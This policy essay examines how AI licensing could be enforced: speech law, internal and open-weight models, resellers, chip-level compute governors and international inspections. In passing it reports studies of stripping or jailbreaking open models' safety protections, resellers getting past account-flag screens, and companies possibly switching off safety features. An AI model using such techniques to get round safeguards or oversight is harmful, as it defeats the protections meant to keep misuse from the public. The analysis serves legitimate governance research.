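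Free speech is the next difficulty. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, challenged a rule that required a licence before he could publish an encryption program called Snuffle. A federal court agreed that his source code was speech. An appeal panel also ruled for him, but did not extend its reasoning to object code, which only machines read. The panel's opinion was later withdrawn, so it is not binding. Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights, which are numbers that hardly anyone could read as a message. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks the status of weights is unclear and would build speech protections into any licence regardless.

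Courts have long accepted some licensing of expression. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly, go to court promptly and carry the burden of proof. If judges applied these rules to AI, Anthropic's draft would be easy to defend, because it would already require the government to go to court. Schemes that make the developer prove safety, as Aguirre's and ControlAI's do, would be harder to defend. If judges decided that model weights are not speech, the developer could be required to prove safety, as a reactor operator is.

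The scope of a licence might also affect whether American courts would allow it. A rule that let a model discuss chemistry but not politics would restrict speech by its content, which those courts rarely allow. A rule against running code or sending payments without a person's approval should be much safer legally because it restricts actions.

Mark and Scher think the constitutional guarantee of due process poses little risk, provided the law states what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. For example, a regulator might approve a training plan and promise a licence if the model passes agreed tests. A developer that has spent a billion dollars relying on that promise has a stronger claim to a hearing than one that has only applied for a licence.

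### Secret research and the Atomic Energy Act

Some proposals would restrict research as well as products. The draft treaty by Yudkowsky and Soares would ban publishing or teaching certain work on AI, which would be much harder to defend constitutionally than restrictions on products. Mark and Scher regard the ban as a classic prior restraint, a government order that forbids speech before it occurs. Courts presume such orders unconstitutional unless the speech threatens direct, immediate and irreparable harm.

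The nuclear precedent is the Atomic Energy Act, which since 1946 has treated information about designing atomic weapons and producing fissile material as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even a private citizen with no access to government files. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Scientists had started keeping nuclear research secret before any law required it. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard and others held back papers on nuclear fission, including one with a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got the measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of.

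Courts have hardly tested the Atomic Energy Act against the First Amendment. In 1979 the government obtained an order that stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which the writer had compiled largely from public sources. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published similar information, and no higher court ruled on whether the law was valid.

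The precedent therefore shows that Congress can pass such a law and that one judge would enforce it for a hydrogen bomb. A judge would find it harder to see direct and immediate harm in a paper on cheaper training methods, which might help build a better medical model as easily as a dangerous one. Mark and Scher acknowledge that the government might have to convince a court that misaligned AI meets the test. The government would have a better chance with narrow technical details, such as a working method for removing a model's protections against helping with pathogens, than with a field of research that thousands of people already know.

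## Can sales limits hold against internal use, downloadable models and foreign suppliers?

Even if Congress passed a licensing law and the courts upheld it, the law would not cover AI that nobody in the United States sells. A developer can keep its best model for internal use, and a customer can download a model for free or get access from a reseller or a company abroad.

### Models that never leave the company

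Internal deployment means a developer's use of its own model inside the company, without selling or releasing it. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) is an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources. The sources describe unreleased models that are far more powerful than the ones on sale and that both companies have struggled to make safe enough to release. Employees are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some think the companies should stop training new ones.

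Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility starts in training and includes how it uses models itself. Mills reports that unreleased models were behind the Hugging Face hack, which supports this view. Developers may also give their own models extensive access, as Anthropic has.

A ban on sales might increase internal use. A developer barred from selling an expensive model can still have it do research, including research on the next model. But it would also lose the revenue that pays for such models, so it might train fewer of them. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter on enforcement in *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre warns that once a system is finished, people will be under enormous pressure to use it and tempted to leak or steal it. He would therefore set limits before training.

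Developers could also sell a model's work instead of the model. Mills reports that some people want frontier AI to stay inside the companies that develop it, which would offer products in science, mathematics and other fields. If the law banned the sale of a chemistry model, its developer could still sell a list of new catalysts that the model found, because the customer would never use the model itself. There is a reasonable case for allowing this, since chemists can check the list before the sale, but the developer would still be running the model with all its abilities.

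Only a rule on training or running a model can restrict a developer's internal use of it. Reactor licensing works this way, since an operator needs permission to run a reactor even if it never sells electricity. Aguirre's computation caps and ControlAI's training licence would apply to a model with no customers, whereas the June order and most of the EU's duties depend on release.

Inspectors would find a company's internal use of AI harder to check than its sales. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage thinks inspectors could probably keep track of the ten largest data centres. He is much less sure that they could tell if a company had switched off a safety feature because it was slowing down automated research. Inspectors who worked on site every day, as the NRC's do at reactors, would have a better chance of noticing.

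### Models that anyone can download

A company can build a business on an open-weight model without buying anything from its developer. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report by the Republican chairs of two House committees on American companies' use of Chinese models. Airbnb, for example, runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, and Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb and DoorDash both told the investigators that they had no commercial agreement with a Chinese developer and had paid none of them. A law against selling these models would therefore not have applied to either company's use of them.

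An application licence would work better here. Airbnb is a large company that a regulator could easily find, and under ControlAI's scheme it would need permission for its assistant even though the model was free. But the regulator would have to know which model was inside the product. The House chairs point out that companies can adapt a downloaded model, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

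Late enforcement would also be expensive. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families, each costing at least 5,000 dollars to run, and estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months. The chairs recall that Congress had to fund a five-billion-dollar programme to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment from American networks. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that they want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The rule would be limited, but it would apply where the government can require suppliers to disclose which models they run.

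An application licence would not restrain a criminal who has downloaded a copy of a model. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) notes that nobody can recall a released model and that users can remove its protections. The House chairs estimate that removing the protections from GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, costs a few thousand dollars of computing.

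Many attackers don't need to get around sales limits, because they can download a capable model. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's protections in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against protected Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu, but the US government's testers also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks at the time.

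Only a rule requiring developers to get permission before publishing a model's weights closes this route, and it works only on developers the government can punish. It would also hinder some beneficial uses. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for the Māori language, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves on a phone with no signal. A rule confined to frontier models would spare these small systems, but it would still affect a hospital that wanted to run a leading model on its own computers to keep patients' records private. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

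### How many months a limit buys

If open-weight models remain legal somewhere, a sales limit only delays the spread of an ability. The delay depends on how far open models trail the frontier. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures an open model's lag from the day a proprietary model on public sale first matched its score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind by this measure, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

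Other estimates are a little longer. In May Epoch AI put the average lag on its general index at four months. For hacking, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave six to seven months in October. All these figures compare open models with models that people outside the laboratories could use. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so the lag behind their internal models is probably longer.

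Even a delay of a few months can be useful. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before GLM-5.3 arrived with similar abilities five months later. But five months would be too short to develop and distribute a vaccine for an unknown virus.

If the United States froze the capability of AI models on sale at its December 2026 level and foreign developers kept up their pace, a free download might match the best legal American product within three to six months. After that, the freeze would mostly send customers to foreign models with weaker protections. But foreign developers might not keep up their pace. The House chairs contend that much of China's apparent progress comes from copying American models' answers through proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. A laboratory can't copy a model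 it can't query, so restricting access would slow foreign developers too, though nobody knows by how much.

A constant lag can also mislead, because both sides keep improving. In December 2026 AISI found that the gap had broadly held, but that Kimi K3.1 Pro now performed about as well as Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, argues for judging Chinese systems by what they can do and not only by how far behind they are. That is the right approach for a legislator who fears a particular ability, such as breaking into a hospital's computers, because a limit on American sales can't keep that ability from attackers once an open model has it.

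### Resold access and foreign companies

Even when a model stays on its developer's servers, people the developer would refuse can still use it through resellers, who open accounts, sometimes under false names, and charge others to use them. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It attributed the low cost of these attacks to hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

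Resale weakens the rule, described earlier, of closing an account after three flags. With a screen that catches 99 percent of forbidden requests, one account gives a user about a 3 percent chance of success. A reseller with 50 accounts can offer 150 attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰ ≈ 78 percent.

A licence limited to named users fails in the same way, because the developer sees only the reseller. Developers could be required to verify customers and look for accounts that behave alike or share payment details. ControlAI proposes a similar duty for data centres. Neither rule would stop every reseller, but both would make new accounts scarcer and more expensive.

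Foreign companies that sell access openly are a different problem. The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who provides AI in the EU, but Aguirre thinks its enforcement against American companies is weak. A fine matters to a company with European revenue or staff, but hardly to one that gives its weights away from a country that will not collect it. This may change as Chinese developers look for income. The House chairs note that new licences already require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, which would give a regulator contracts and payments to examine.

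The British agency's findings also suggest that spending on defence would help whatever happens to sales limits. The agency saw no attackers exploiting new kinds of weakness, and judged that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The hacking software was also easy to detect, although the agency warns that future tools may be stealthier.

### How chips could enforce a limit

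The rules so far depend on finding a person or company to hold responsible. Aguirre would also build enforcement into AI chips, which are much harder to copy than models. Each chip would sign messages with a secret cryptographic key that its owner could not read, so the remote governor described earlier could check that a message came from a particular chip. By default the governor would be the company that sold the chip, but the system could require signatures from several governors so that none had sole control.

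The first step is to establish where a chip is. The governor sends a message from a station at a known place and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that takes 4 milliseconds puts the chip within

300,000 km per second × 0.004 seconds ÷ 2 = 600 km

of the station. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer. With several stations the governor can narrow down the location, and a chip in a forbidden country could shut itself off.

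The chips that train a large model have to exchange data very quickly, so another option is to limit which chips can connect. Each chip would carry a list of the chips it may connect to, and the hardware would block all other connections. If the lists kept groups to about 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a group running at full speed would need more than three years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer could try to split the training among many groups with slow links between them, which is one reason the draft treaty by Yudkowsky and Soares restricts research on this kind of training.

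The third mechanism meters computation. The governor permits a certain amount, and the chips stop when they have used it up unless the governor renews the permit. A permit for 10²³ FLOP would run a cluster performing 10¹⁸ FLOP per second for about 28 hours. The governor could switch a model off by withholding the next permit. A related control could limit how fast a model runs.

Finally, the chips could produce a cryptographic proof that a model was trained with particular code, particular data and a particular amount of computation. A regulator could then check the total computation a developer declares. Aguirre would start with quarterly good-faith estimates and gradually move to cryptographically attested figures for each output.

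Together these controls would catch a large unlicensed training run whether the developer meant to sell the model, publish it or use it internally. They would do much less to limit the use of a model that is already public, because people can run it on chips without a governor.

### Privacy, cheaper hardware and consumer chips

The obvious objection to monitoring computation is that it could become surveillance. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre answers that the governor needs only measurements of computing activity, with no access to data or models, that anyone could inspect the monitoring software, and that only a handful of large companies would have to take part. He concedes that at the national level the scheme looks a lot like nationalising computation, but he considers that safer than a merger between governments and the companies that own the most powerful AI.

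The reply to the privacy objection works fairly well for a limit on training, but not for a licence for a defined use, because enforcing its terms would require the governor to look at what people were doing.

Cheaper hardware is a more serious problem in the long run. Aguirre cites a study that found the cost of a given level of hardware performance falling by about 30 percent a year, and the computation needed for a given result in image recognition falling 2.5-fold a year. If both trends applied to language models, a training run that costs 100 million dollars today would cost about 34 million in three years with cheaper hardware alone, and about 2 million with both trends, which far more people could afford.

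Aguirre replies that a control still gives people more time even if it will eventually weaken. But the scheme is unobtrusive only while dangerous models need enormous amounts of computing power. As that need falls, the caps would have to be lowered until they applied to smaller clusters, and eventually perhaps to single chips. A government would then have to monitor many more people or let the limit lapse.

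For now, chips for ordinary computers are much less powerful than those used in advanced AI, so most buyers would not notice restrictions on AI chips. Aguirre accepts that the two markets may come to overlap. That would happen sooner for running models than for training them, because anyone who downloads a model can run it without training it. Secure hardware has a good record in phones, which owners can lock remotely after a theft. But unlike most phone thieves, a government could take apart hundreds of chips in a laboratory to defeat it.

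A country could also make its own chips without a governor. The House Select Committee on China found in April 2026 that China still could not make frontier AI chips at the scale and quality its ambitions require. But another congressional body found, according to The News, that China's open AI ecosystem lets it innovate close to the frontier despite its shortage of computing power. Chip controls can slow a determined country, but so far they have not kept China far behind.

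### When a government refuses

Inspectors can find that a country has broken a rule without being able to make it stop. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues explain in *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) that the IAEA can inspect and report but cannot take action itself. Its board can refer a country to the UN Security Council, which may impose sanctions or authorise force.

Iran is the best-documented case. An opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and IAEA inspectors then found that the country had violated its obligations. After years of sanctions, Iran agreed in 2015 to limit its programme and accept extensive monitoring in return for relief. The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. Iran kept to the terms at first, as the IAEA confirmed, and then gradually stopped complying.

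Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, although Brundage observes that hardly anyone doubted the agency's main conclusions. But the two allies apparently disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon. Brundage calls this the "last mile" problem, because inspectors can measure large-scale enrichment much more easily than they can determine what a government has decided.

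Other agreements have failed in different ways, as the cases that Wasil and colleagues describe show.

| Case | How the breach became known | What the agreement could do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | Defectors revealed the programme | Nothing effective, since the treaty had no formal inspections |
| Syrian chemical weapons | Syria used them and did not comply with inspections | Members suspended some of Syria's rights and privileges |
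| Russia and New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals | Russia openly refused inspections | Nothing compelled Russia to readmit inspectors |

Better detection would have helped only in the Soviet case. Russia's refusal was public from the start.

An "IAEA for AI" would also struggle to get sanctions imposed for breaches by the two countries that matter most, the United States and China, because both can veto Security Council resolutions. The agency might also have little time to respond. Brundage uses the idea of breakout time, the time a country needs to build a weapon once it has decided to. The 2015 nuclear deal aimed to keep Iran's at around a year. For AI, he thinks some dangerous changes might take hours or even seconds, though others could take months. Even a very large training run may take only a month or so, and a government that expelled inspectors could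 finish one before diplomats agreed on a response.

Metered chips have an advantage over nuclear inspections because they allow automatic penalties as well as detection. If a government cut off the governor, its chips would stop working when their permits ran out, without a United Nations vote. But a country would first have to accept them, and neither the United States nor China is likely to let the other control its chips. Requiring both governments to sign the permits would not solve this, because either could then stop the other's work by refusing to sign.

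### What the United States and China have agreed

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported that month in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. If one country's AI agents broke into the other's systems, a call might prevent either side from mistaking an accident for an attack.

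Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump spoke of agreement on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

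The two governments have announced no inspections and no common limit on the models that companies may train, sell or publish. Even if they wrote down the military promise, it would be hard to verify for the same reason that Iran's intentions are. An inspector can count the chips in a data centre, but cannot easily tell whether an officer weighed a machine's recommendation or simply approved it.
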